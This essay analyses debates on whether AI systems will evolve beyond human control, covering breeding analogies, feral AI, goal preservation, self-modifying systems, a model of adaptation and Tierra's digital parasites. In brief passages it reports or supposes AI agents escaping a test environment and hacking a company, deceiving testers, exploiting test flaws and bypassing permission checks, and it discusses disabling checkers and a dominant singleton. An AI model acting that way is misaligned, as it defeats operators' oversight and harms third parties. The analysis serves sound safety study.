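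Boudry answers the objection with the example of chess computers. For decades, developers have selected these machines for playing strength, and the machines now far outplay the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He argues that a system acquires a desire for dominance only if someone programs it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, so greater capability alone does not create one.

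Chess computers are good evidence that superhuman skill need not bring a desire to escape. But the objection is mainly about the ability to escape, which skill at chess doesn't provide. A sheepdog that learns to open gates is harder to keep in, whatever its attitude to the farmer. Similarly, a general agent that writes software, finds security flaws and persuades people has skills that could defeat its operators' controls.

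Boudry and Friederich draw the same distinction. They write that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is, how its developers trained it or how it affects the world. It lacks what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "situational awareness". They also report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, because such systems will be more powerful. The chess example therefore involves the kind of system that raises the least concern.

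Boudry's list of possible origins is also too short, because it omits training by reward and punishment, which is neither direct programming nor thousands of generations of blind selection. A reader of Boudry's essay argued that a chess engine can win without wanting anything, but that the best machine for raising a country's GDP would pursue that aim by whatever unusual means worked. Developers cannot write such an aim directly into the machine. They can only reward and punish what it does, so it might learn a different aim that happened to score well in training. The reader's claim that complex tasks make "wanting" almost inevitable is unproven, but the chess example does not refute it.

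Readers commenting on Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* (2026) raised a more recent case. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called this functional self-preservation. That goes too far, since an agent can evade detection because detection would interrupt its task. The incident did not require any evolution, but it does suggest that capable general agents can escape control while pursuing a task people gave them, which no chess computer has done.

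### Whether many breeders are still in control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich largely assume centralised control. Once developers publish a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, each choosing for their own reasons and often without thinking about breeding at all. He adds that people's varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on a single selfish type, just as dog breeders took their animals in many directions.

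This is a good answer to the claim that selection has become blind, but a weaker one to the claim that people have lost control. Boudry and Friederich explain that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with deliberate breeding, then discussed what he called "unconscious selection", and only then turned to natural selection. In the intermediate case, people keep the animals they like with no plan for the breed, so they control what happens to each animal but not what the breed becomes.

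The same could happen with AI assistants. Suppose one assistant in a hundred behaves in a way that makes its users fond of it. Every month, users delete 20 per cent of the ordinary assistants but only 10 per cent of the endearing ones, and they replace the deleted assistants with copies of those that remain, in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of endearing to ordinary assistants grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 each month, so the endearing ones become a majority after 40 months. Users would have produced this result through their own choices without choosing it, and they may not have noticed it happening.

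Varied user preferences would keep AI systems diverse only in the traits that users disagree about. Dog breeders disagreed about size and coat, so dogs became diverse in both. But if nearly every user is reluctant to delete an endearing assistant, that trait will spread among coding assistants and tutors alike.

Many breeders also make an extreme choice more likely. If 10,000 people modify a public model independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one that spreads without human help, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

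1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A breeding mistake is harder to contain in a program than in a dog, because an escaped program could make a thousand copies of itself overnight. Once the program is spreading by itself, no one is breeding it anymore, although Boudry can still say that a person started the process.

Asking what the breeders can still do would therefore be more useful than counting them. A group of breeders retains meaningful control if its members can notice a harmful trait spreading and withdraw the variants that have it. A company can usually do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but not with one whose weights it has published. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, and one candidate would be the share of running copies that some identifiable party could shut down.

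### Bad breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if companies select for docility, others may undo their work later. Platforms may favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, and attackers will favour systems that attack well. This later selection could bring back "selfish" traits.

Boudry agrees that this may happen but denies that it is blind evolution. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, and the harm came from the pursuit of profit. In the same way, someone who breeds an AI system for attacks gets what they want. Boudry sees no more reason to call the system selfish than to say that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more willing to talk this way, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high.

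On terminology, Boudry has the better case, because human motives already explain why attackers want effective weapons. His answer also has a practical use, because if the harm comes from people's intentions, governments can prohibit the uses, punish the users and hold the sellers liable. These remedies work less well when the breeder is anonymous or out of reach, and they don't control a self-copying weapon after its release. Human intent would explain why the weapon was released, but not which of its variants later became common.

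Spam that evades filters is a harder case for Boudry. A spammer may want messages to get through without caring how. If an automated system generates thousands of variants and resends the ones the filters miss, the spammer's aim explains why the process runs, but the filters determine which traits survive. This is still breeding only in the loose sense that people pay for the system.

### Deception that did not evolve

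Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that models already show skill at deception under ordinary safety measures, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe.

Boudry thinks much apparent deception comes from a model's ability to continue stories. A model given a scenario about a rogue AI writes text that suits a rogue AI, just as it writes declarations of love when given a romance. He adds that deception would count as a Darwinian trait only if deceptive systems had outcompeted honest ones over many generations. At present, developers retrain models that they catch deceiving people, which creates pressure against deception.

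In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry connects deception with interests. A moth whose wings mimic something dangerous doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes become more common when the deception works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

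Boudry is probably right that the deception seen in current AI systems did not evolve by natural selection. But this does not answer the objection, because deception gives a system leverage however the deception arose, as Müller and colleagues reply. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

His claim about the missing stake holds after deployment but is less convincing before it, since developers keep and copy models whose deception they fail to detect in testing. This selection can happen without the model caring about it, as it does with the moth.

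Boudry and Friederich anticipated a version of this argument and considered it close to circular. An AI system that hides its selfish aims to survive selection must already have those aims, so selection cannot have first produced them. This is a fair reply to the claim that breeding alone will create scheming systems. But a system that habitually gives whatever answers testers reward could mislead them without having any selfish aims.

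### The exchange in PNAS

On 2 July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral", together with a reply. Boudry describes the letter as a condensed version of his earlier essay. In the line that Müller and colleagues quote, he calls their assessment of how close the world is to "a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. Both sides agree that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree mainly about how near it is and what governments should do in the meantime.

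Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and to the fact that Hendrycks shares their "intuition" that regulators should act at once. The agreement would count for more if the two had reached it independently, but Müller and colleagues had read Hendrycks and cite him in support of their argument.

Boudry objects that precaution also harms people. He blames excessive fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He argues that when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, they exposed people to a disease that caused far more clots. But he allows that a narrower precautionary principle might apply to truly catastrophic and irreversible dangers.

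These examples weaken Müller and colleagues' conclusion more than they weaken the Rio principle, which already takes cost into account. Their proposals also differ in cost. Few people would lose much from a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the open, and Boudry supports one. Complete central control over the copying of all AI would be far more expensive, and his examples are strongest against that proposal.

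The dispute over COVID-19 began when the original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry replied that the virus's ancestors had lived in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, during which selection made these viruses good at spreading, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues say that he misunderstood them, and that their comparison was about known routes of infection that regulators could have restricted.

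Boudry doubts that anyone knew all those routes, and points out that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He says stricter rules on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have lowered the risk. He is right that "all conceivable routes" is an overstatement, but lowering a risk is still a good reason for regulation, and most regulation does no more than that.

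His point about evolutionary history is more important, but it applies only partly to AI. The virus had to acquire its abilities through selection because nobody was training it. A language model can learn to find security flaws from its training, so a feral AI might start with abilities that no feral ancestor had evolved. It would still lack a long record of surviving without help, and that difference would probably be large at first.

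### What feral AI would inherit

A reader of Boudry's essay distinguished wild wolves, which people never bred, from feral dogs, which descend from animals that people did breed. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. The reader argued that there is no wild AI, so any AI that escaped would probably keep much of the docility its developers had selected for.

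Biologists have found some support for the comparison. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, reviewed what happens to domesticated animals and plants that return to living without human help, and found that feral populations do not simply revert to what their ancestors were. Domestication reduced brain size in many mammals, for example, and most feral mammals have not regained it. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* predicted that about 200 years in a demanding new environment would have enlarged the brains of Australia's feral pigs, but found that the pigs had not regained the brain size of wild boar.

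There are exceptions. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* reports that feral mink had braincases 22 to 30 per cent larger, relative to body size, than farmed mink. Much of the difference came from the feral mink's smaller bodies, since braincases were about the same size in both groups.

Behaviour matters more for AI than brain size, and the evidence on behaviour is less reassuring. Gering and colleagues report that feral roosters were more aggressive towards other roosters and more wary of predators than domestic ones. Farmers bred rice to stop scattering its seeds, but some feral rice in the United States has regained that ability through changes elsewhere in the genome. A population can apparently recover a lost behaviour without reversing the change that removed it. Gering and colleagues caution that many studies compared feral animals with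 domestic relatives that were not their ancestors, so feral life may not explain every difference.

Which traits feral AI kept would depend on how each one affected copying. A polite writing style might persist indefinitely because it would make no difference. Refusing to break into other people's computers would be a serious handicap for a program that needed somewhere to run. Suppose 99 per cent of the copies refuse, and a program that refuses leaves 9 copies for every 10 left by one that doesn't. The refusers would fall to about half the population after 44 generations and to about 1 per cent after 88. Feral pigs have lived in Australia for two centuries, but a program that copied itself once an hour would go through 88 generations in less than four days.

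## The case that self-modifying systems will direct their own development

AI systems might also do the selecting themselves, in which case their evolution would escape human control without becoming blind.

### From tools to self-modifying tools

The idea is older than AI agents. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin expected this evolution to be extremely fast because the organisms would have some conscious control over their own reproduction.

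Farmer and Belin start from human culture, in which speech and writing pass on what people have learned. They estimate that people needed perhaps fifty thousand years of culture to reach the Moon, which is very little time by the standards of biological evolution. They attribute the speed to people passing on acquired knowledge directly and designing things instead of guessing at random. But people could not redesign their own brains this way. A computer-based organism would store its "genome" in a form that a computer can read and edit, so it could improve its body in the same way that people improve their ideas.

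Farmer and Belin expected control to pass gradually to the machines. At first people would edit the machines' genomes for commercial reasons, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. As the machines became more intelligent, they would increasingly be able to make the edits themselves. Farmer and Belin illustrate this with a giraffe that decides longer necks would be useful and alters its calves' genes, whereas a giraffe in Lamarck's theory simply passes on its stretched neck.

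The giraffe in the example chooses what its calves inherit, but not how many of them survive or how many calves other giraffes have. Design can therefore replace blind variation without replacing selection. Farmer and Belin seem to accept this, since they expected economic and political pressures to drive the machines' development. They retell the background to Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which rival powers put weapons into orbit and make them self-reproducing because material is hard to lift into space. Engineers design the early satellites for a purpose, but the satellites evolve into a ring of hostile machines that nobody designed and that the planet below cannot control.

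Systems can direct their own development to different degrees. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how long a system's changes last, how much of itself it can change, and how much of the cycle of proposing, judging and adopting changes it runs without outsiders. An agent might keep its notes for years, for example, but have no influence over the test that decides which notes it keeps. The paper reserves "recursive development" for systems that alter the procedures behind their own later changes. Many current systems carry improvements forward without altering those procedures.

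### Why a system would protect its goals

A system whose goals drifted as it rewrote itself would hardly be directing its own development. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would usually try to prevent such drift, because a system that judges changes by its present goals will reject most changes to those goals.

Suppose a system's goal is to cure people of malaria, and it expects to cure a million. One possible edit would improve its chemistry, and it would then expect to cure 1.2 million. Another would give it the goal of composing music, and it would cure nobody. The system accepts the first edit and rejects the second, however good the music might be. The rule is:

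adopt a change if E(*U* | change) > E(*U* | no change)

Here *U* measures success by the system's present goal, and E is the expected value. The same *U* appears on both sides, so the system judges both outcomes by its present goal, not by the goal it would have after the edit. The argument does not require the system to fear change or be attached to its identity.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might benefit from adopting a goal of retaliating at any cost if rivals who could inspect its code then left it alone. The edit would serve its present goal, so the exception follows from the same rule. This also means competition can give a system a reason to change its goals.

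The argument explains why a system would try to preserve its goals, but doesn't show that it could. It assumes that the system has a definite *U* to consult and can predict how an edit will affect it. A language model's tendencies are spread across billions of weights, with no separate file that contains its goals. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which narrow changes to a model's training affected its behaviour much more widely. The malaria system might accept the chemistry edit without noticing that the edit had also slightly changed what it counted as a cure.

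### Proof before every rewrite

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would deal with this problem by requiring proof. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, code, environment and the reward it should maximise. One part of its program works on the task while another searches for proofs about the program itself.

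Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for others. The rewrite can alter any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine makes this comparison because a rewrite that raises the reward by 5 per cent might rule out a later one that would raise it by 50 per cent. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, relative to its axioms. If the axioms were true and described the right goal, the machine could rewrite itself any number of times without harming that goal.

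One difficulty is the number of possible proofs. If a proof has 50 steps with 10 options for each, there are 10^50 candidates. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10^24 years. Some useful rewrites also can't be proved useful, a limit related to undecidability.

But systems no longer have to search blindly through every candidate. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026), describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours writing out and verifying the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

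Deciding what to prove is probably the greater obstacle. Fluid flow has exact equations, but nobody can write axioms that fully describe a hospital, a stock market or the people who use an AI system. A proof about such things would be only as good as the description it started from. A coding agent might one day prove that a rewrite will make its programs run faster, but to prove that the rewrite will make them better for users, it would need a formal definition of "better".

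Practical systems therefore rely on tests, which can miss rare failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after Schmidhuber's design but requires no proofs.

### How small losses add up

A small chance of damage becomes important when a system changes itself many times. Suppose each generation passes on a goal intact with probability 0.999, and a lost goal never comes back. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 generations is

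0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

After 693 generations, the goal is more likely to have been lost than kept. Hendrycks considers a thousand modifications an hour possible, and if each one counted as a generation, the system would reach that point in under an hour.

To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goal over 1,000 generations, the system must damage it in no more than about one in 100,000 changes. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to examine about 300,000 changes and find no damage. They would also need a test that never missed damage, which is the harder requirement.

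The calculation looks much better if something can repair the goal. Suppose each generation still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an intact goal, but a damaged goal has a 1 in 10 chance of repair. In the long run, the goal is intact in a share of generations equal to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

The system itself may be poorly suited to repairing changes to its goal. By Omohundro's argument, a system rejects large, obvious changes to its goal because it judges proposals by the goal it currently has. If a small change has already gone unnoticed, the system will judge by the changed goal and reject a return to the original for the same reason. A careful system might prepare for this by setting up a separate checker with a copy of the original goal. Later versions of the system might try to disable the checker, so it would have to stay beyond their control.

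Losses can begin without an edit to the goal. Gong and colleagues describe two hypothetical coding agents that both find a way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut. Gong and colleagues call a gradual shift away from a system's intended goals "intent drift", but they caution that existing studies of deceptive and misaligned models do not by themselves establish drift over successive updates. The figure of 0.999 is also just an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for a system that rewrites itself over many generations.

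### Competition and the need for a single power

Even if every system preserved its goals perfectly, the mix of goals in the world could still change. Suppose 100 systems start at the same size, and each can double in size every year if it puts all its resources into growth. One system does this, while the other 99 use a tenth of their resources for something else they value and grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year. The first system gains on each of the others by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.11 a year, and after 44 years it is larger than all of them combined. Most of the systems' computing power then serves the first system's goals, even though no system has changed its own.

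The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this kind of argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that competition might eliminate activities that people value for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship, if beings who dropped them reproduced faster. In his view, only a "singleton" could reliably prevent this. A singleton is a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control its territory effectively. It could be a world government or a dominant AI system. He thought even a shared moral code might qualify if it included ways of enforcing itself.

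Bostrom argues that a single agency is required because voluntary restraint puts those who practise it at a disadvantage. If 99 systems agree to limit their growth and one refuses, that one gains. But the 99 start with nearly all the resources and could stop the other system while it is small. The example assumes that they do nothing for 44 years. Bostrom might answer that a coalition able to police every newcomer is already a singleton, and his definition is broad enough to allow this. That makes his claim more plausible, but we can infer less from it about how much power anyone would have to centralise.

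Self-directed development could therefore lead to very different results. One dominant system might determine the course of its own development, while many competing systems, each directing its own development, would together form something like the ecosystem scenario.

### Selection inside a single system

According to one argument, even a singleton could not suppress selection among its own parts. A fully autonomous AI would have to run mines, factories and data centres, and replace machines as they wore out. Those machines and the code on them would differ in many small ways. Any difference that made a component last longer or get copied more often would tend to become more common, whether or not it served the system's goal. A controller could look for such differences, but it could monitor only a small part of how its components affected one another and the outside world. It would also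 need something to correct its own errors, and that corrector would need a corrector too.

Tumours, which arise through selection among an animal's own cells, offer some support for this. But most animals keep such selection under control long enough to reproduce.

Software can detect copying errors by a method that cells lack. A program can compute a short fingerprint of a file and compare it with the fingerprint of the original. With a standard 256-bit fingerprint, about one in 10^77 random copying errors would escape detection. A competent AI system could therefore practically eliminate accidental mutation in stored code.

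The fingerprint helps much less with deliberate changes. A system that learns has to alter some of its code, and the fingerprint shows only that a file has changed, not whether the change was good. The system could keep its goals in a fixed core, store many copies of that core, and let only the other parts learn. This would probably protect the text of the goals, but the learning parts might still come to interpret or follow them differently.

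The argument also needs more than variation among components to show that they would evolve. Suppose a central planner orders every replacement part from a stored design. A part that happens to last 20 per cent longer stays in service longer, but the next part still comes from the same design, so the advantage does not build up. Selection requires a component's own effects to lead to more components like it. A planner that learned from experience might make this happen by ordering more of whatever had lasted. Some selection inside a large AI system therefore seems likely, but it would not necessarily overpower the system's goals eventually. That would depend on how quickly harmful variants spread and how quickly the system found them, and the argument includes no estimate of either rate.

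### A model of three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao compare blind selection, learning and self-directed search in one mathematical model of a population that has to adapt after its environment changes. The population could be programs that each prepare for one of two kinds of task, A or B. Every program in a generation then faces the same task, which is A with probability *p*. Programs that prepared for the right task each leave *m* copies, and the others leave none.

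A lineage is a program and its descendants. If a fraction *f* of a large lineage prepares for A, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when A arrives and *m*(1 − *f*) when B arrives. Its expected growth, in logarithms, is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If A arrives nine times in ten, the best lineage has nine-tenths of its members prepare for A. A lineage that prepared only for A would grow faster until the first B, which would wipe it out.

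Lo and Zhao define "growth regret" as the expected growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f*:

growth regret = *p* log(*p* ÷ *f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *f*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the regret is

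0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats per generation

Suppose that one program in a million belongs to an optimal lineage, with *f* = 0.9, and the rest have *f* = 0.5. The ratio of optimal to ordinary programs rises by a factor of 1.8 whenever A arrives and falls to a fifth of its previous value whenever B arrives, so each B cancels the gain from nearly three As. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.37 per generation. It has to rise by log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 for optimal programs to become as common as ordinary ones, which takes about 38 generations on average.

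This is Darwinian evolution in the model, because neither lineage changes its behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare it with two other mechanisms that let the badly adapted lineage improve. Under Lamarckian evolution, each generation closes a fixed fraction *λ* of the remaining gap between the lineage's behaviour and the best behaviour, and its descendants inherit the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, the agent first chooses a number *n* and makes that many variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then improves as it would under Lamarckian evolution.

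In the main simulation, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and learning closes a tenth of the gap each generation. The agent makes one variant at a time, and each variant can close at most half the gap. Lo and Zhao ran the simulation 200,000 times.

| Mechanism | How the population adapts | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks | Average generations until 1% of the regret remains |
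|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Better lineages outgrow worse ones | 2Δ | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Selection, plus inherited learning | −2 log(1 − *λ*) | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Selection and inherited learning, plus search | −2 log(1 − *λ*) + 2*G* | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, and *G* is the average gain from the best variant. If the agent tries ten variants per generation instead of one, the last figure falls from 6.2 to 3.9. The improvement is modest because no variant can close more than half the gap.

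Agent-directed evolution always has a higher long-run rate than Lamarckian evolution, because search adds a positive amount. Lamarckian evolution is certain to beat Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning is effective enough:

*λ* > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the simulation the threshold is 0.078, so a *λ* of 0.1 is just above it. In the example with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.31, so a lineage that closed only a tenth of the gap per generation would not meet it.

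Adding learning to selection could slow adaptation, because selection depends on the difference between the lineages. As the badly adapted lineage learns, the difference shrinks and the better lineage stops gaining on it. The population then keeps a large, slowly improving majority that selection alone would have replaced.

But the ranking condition applies only to the long run. In the example that starts with one optimal program in a million, learning at 10 per cent per generation cuts regret to 1 per cent of its initial level in 26 generations, while selection alone takes about 45. Selection catches up only when the target is much lower than 1 per cent. For most practical purposes, learners would have a larger advantage than the condition implies.

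In this model, the process is self-directed because the agent chooses *n*. An agent that optimizes only for speed should make as many variants as it can. An agent that also tries to save resources should stop sooner. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning. The agent uses the fewest resources by making nine variants if a single variant could close the whole gap, but only three if a single variant could close at most a fifth of it. The agent searches less on harder problems because each attempt achieves less. This is a much narrower kind of self-direction than Farmer and Belin had in mind, since the agent controls how hard it searches but not what it searches for.

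### When the evaluator aims at the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then let the evaluator make a systematic mistake. Suppose the best behaviour is still 0.9, but the evaluator rewards variants for getting close to 0.7, and learning pulls in the same direction. The lineage moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and stays there. According to the evaluator, its regret has fallen to zero. Its true regret is

0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.12 nats per generation

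More search gets the lineage to 0.7 sooner but cannot reduce its regret below 0.12, because the error is in the evaluator that guides the search. That is still an improvement on the initial regret of 0.37. If the evaluator scored 0.3 highest instead, regret would rise to 0.79 while the measured results continued to improve. Some AI agents have already raised their scores by exploiting flaws in their tests.

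Only the misdirected lineage has lasting regret. Lo and Zhao assume that some individuals already have the best behaviour and keep it. These individuals continue to outreproduce the misdirected ones, so the population's regret eventually falls to zero. Selection corrects the mistake because it depends on how many copies each lineage leaves, regardless of what the evaluator reports.

The correction can be very slow. If the optimal lineage again starts at one in a million and the other lineage moves to 0.7 almost at once, the optimal lineage takes about 120 generations to reach parity instead of 38. If the evaluator's target were 0.85, the regret would be 0.011 and parity would take nearly 1,300 generations. A nearly correct evaluator does less harm in each generation, but its error lasts longer because the lineage it misdirects competes better. If no individual starts with the best behaviour,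 the population never recovers.

### What the model leaves out

The model makes natural selection look like a safeguard, whereas Hendrycks regards it as the danger, as do Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Much of this difference comes from Lo and Zhao's assumption that the same number represents both the behaviour that leaves the most copies and the behaviour that developers want. These could differ for AI systems in the open. If people were best served by 0.9 but programs spread fastest at 0.3, selection would pull the population towards 0.3. The mistaken evaluator at 0.7 would then be closer to what people wanted than natural selection would.

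The model also probably understates the risks of self-improvement. Every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, so no edit breaks the program or damages an ability that the evaluator does not test. The evaluator always identifies the variant closest to its target. The environment changes only once, there are no new mutations, and lineages cannot deceive, steal resources from or disable one another. The parasites and cheats that Müller and colleagues expect therefore cannot appear.

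In another respect, the model may understate the speed of self-improvement. It holds the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator fixed across generations, but an AI system that improved its own methods of improvement could change all of them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such feedback could make adaptation faster and harder to control. The feedback could also change the evaluator over time, and whether the evaluator improves or worsens might matter more than the speed of the search.

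### Four questions on which the three views part

1. **What does evolution produce when nobody directs it?** Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception to appear even in very simple systems, while Boudry thinks that dangerous traits of this kind need a long history of blind selection.
2. **Who does the selecting when AI agents rewrite AI agents?** It could be people, a test that people wrote, the surrounding environment or the agents themselves.
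3. **Can AI systems reproduce and vary without human help?** If they cannot, people can still act as breeders.
4. **How far can anyone predict the long-run course of such evolution?** Self-directed development requires a system to foresee the effects of its own changes, and human control requires people to foresee at least the dangerous ones.

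## What happened when programs were left to evolve by themselves

Since about 1990, researchers have studied undirected evolution with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. In some of these experiments, nobody rewards the programs for anything.

### Why random changes break ordinary programs

Ordinary software is poorly suited to evolution. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) called the machine code of real computers "brittle", meaning that hardly any of the possible sequences of instructions make a working program, so a random change to a working program will almost certainly break it. Ray did not measure this, and the claim is probably a little too strong, since changing a part of the program that never runs does no harm.

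Much of the brittleness comes from the numbers inside instructions. A typical program contains instructions such as "jump to position 57". If a mutation changes 57 to 41, the program carries on from the wrong place. If a mutation inserts an extra instruction near the start, everything after it moves along by one and the jump misses its target. Numbers also increase the size of the language. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has about ten operations in some versions, but Ray calculated that it has about 10^11 different instructions when the attached numbers are included. By comparison, living things build their proteins from only 20 amino acids.

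Real computers copy files almost perfectly, so a population of ordinary programs would have hardly any mutations for selection to act on. Researchers who wanted blind evolution had to introduce copying errors themselves and find a programming language in which some errors were harmless.

### How many errors a population can survive

Too many errors also stop evolution, because they destroy good variants faster than selection can spread them. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971, and biologists call it the error threshold. Suppose the best variant copies itself *s* times as fast as the rest, is *L* symbols long, and has a probability *u* of an error at each symbol. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. The best variant keeps its place only if its perfect copies alone multiply faster than its rivals:

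*s* × (1 − *u*)^*L* > 1, which is roughly *L* × *u* < ln *s*

If the best variant copies twice as fast as the rest, it persists only if its length times its error rate per symbol, *L* × *u*, is below ln 2, or about 0.69. With one error per 2,000 symbols copied, about 60.7 per cent of the copies of a 1,000-symbol program are perfect. The variant then makes about 1.21 perfect copies for each copy a rival makes, so it persists. With one error per 1,000 symbols, only about 36.8 per cent are perfect, and the variant makes about 0.74 perfect copies for each rival copy, so the population loses it even though it copies fastest.

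A smaller advantage is easier to lose. If the best variant copies only 10 per cent faster, *L* × *u* must stay below about 0.095. The formula assumes that every error destroys the advantage, so programs can be longer than it allows if they are written in a language where many errors are harmless.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray designed his Tierra system to avoid brittleness. Its language has only 32 instructions, none with numbers attached. Each instruction is five bits long, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction. Jumps find their targets by pattern instead of position. To run its copying routine, for example, a program searches nearby memory for a short label that marks the routine, which works even if the routine has moved. Ray borrowed this idea from proteins, which find one another by matching shapes.

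Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into a memory that could hold 60,000. The program measured its own length, reserved a space of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. He had written it to debug the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. The system flipped a bit at random about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

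Parasites soon appeared, and Ray traced how one flipped bit could produce them. The ancestor's copying routine had the label 1100, and its last instructions had the label 1110. A mutation that changed 1100 to 1110 made a program mistake its copying routine for its own end. It measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. The 45-instruction offspring had no copying routine, but when it searched for one, it found a neighbour's and ran that. Other forms followed:

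| Organism | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Used its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, while the first parasites failed to spread around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persisted among the resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captured a parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite |
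| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copied itself only when it lay next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Lay between two social programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other |

Parasites typically arose within the first few million instructions, or perhaps ten or twenty generations. One generation took about 300,000 instructions, because a full memory held about 375 ancestors and each needed 813 instructions to make another copy. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or several thousand generations, but only about 17 hours on the larger computers that Ray used.

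Nobody wrote parasitism into the ancestor, but Ray's rules made it possible and advantageous. Programs could not overwrite their neighbours, but they could read and run their neighbours' code. He also studied these communities under settings that favoured small programs. If each program gets the same processor time, one with 45 instructions to copy finishes sooner than one with 80. The experiment therefore supports the claim that parasites evolve almost at once when programs can use one another's code and gain by being short.

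The parasites in Tierra did not wipe out their hosts, which agrees with Boudry's remark that parasites rarely do. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to reproduce, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and only 8 were left after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite. Hyper-parasites, however, did drive the parasites to extinction.

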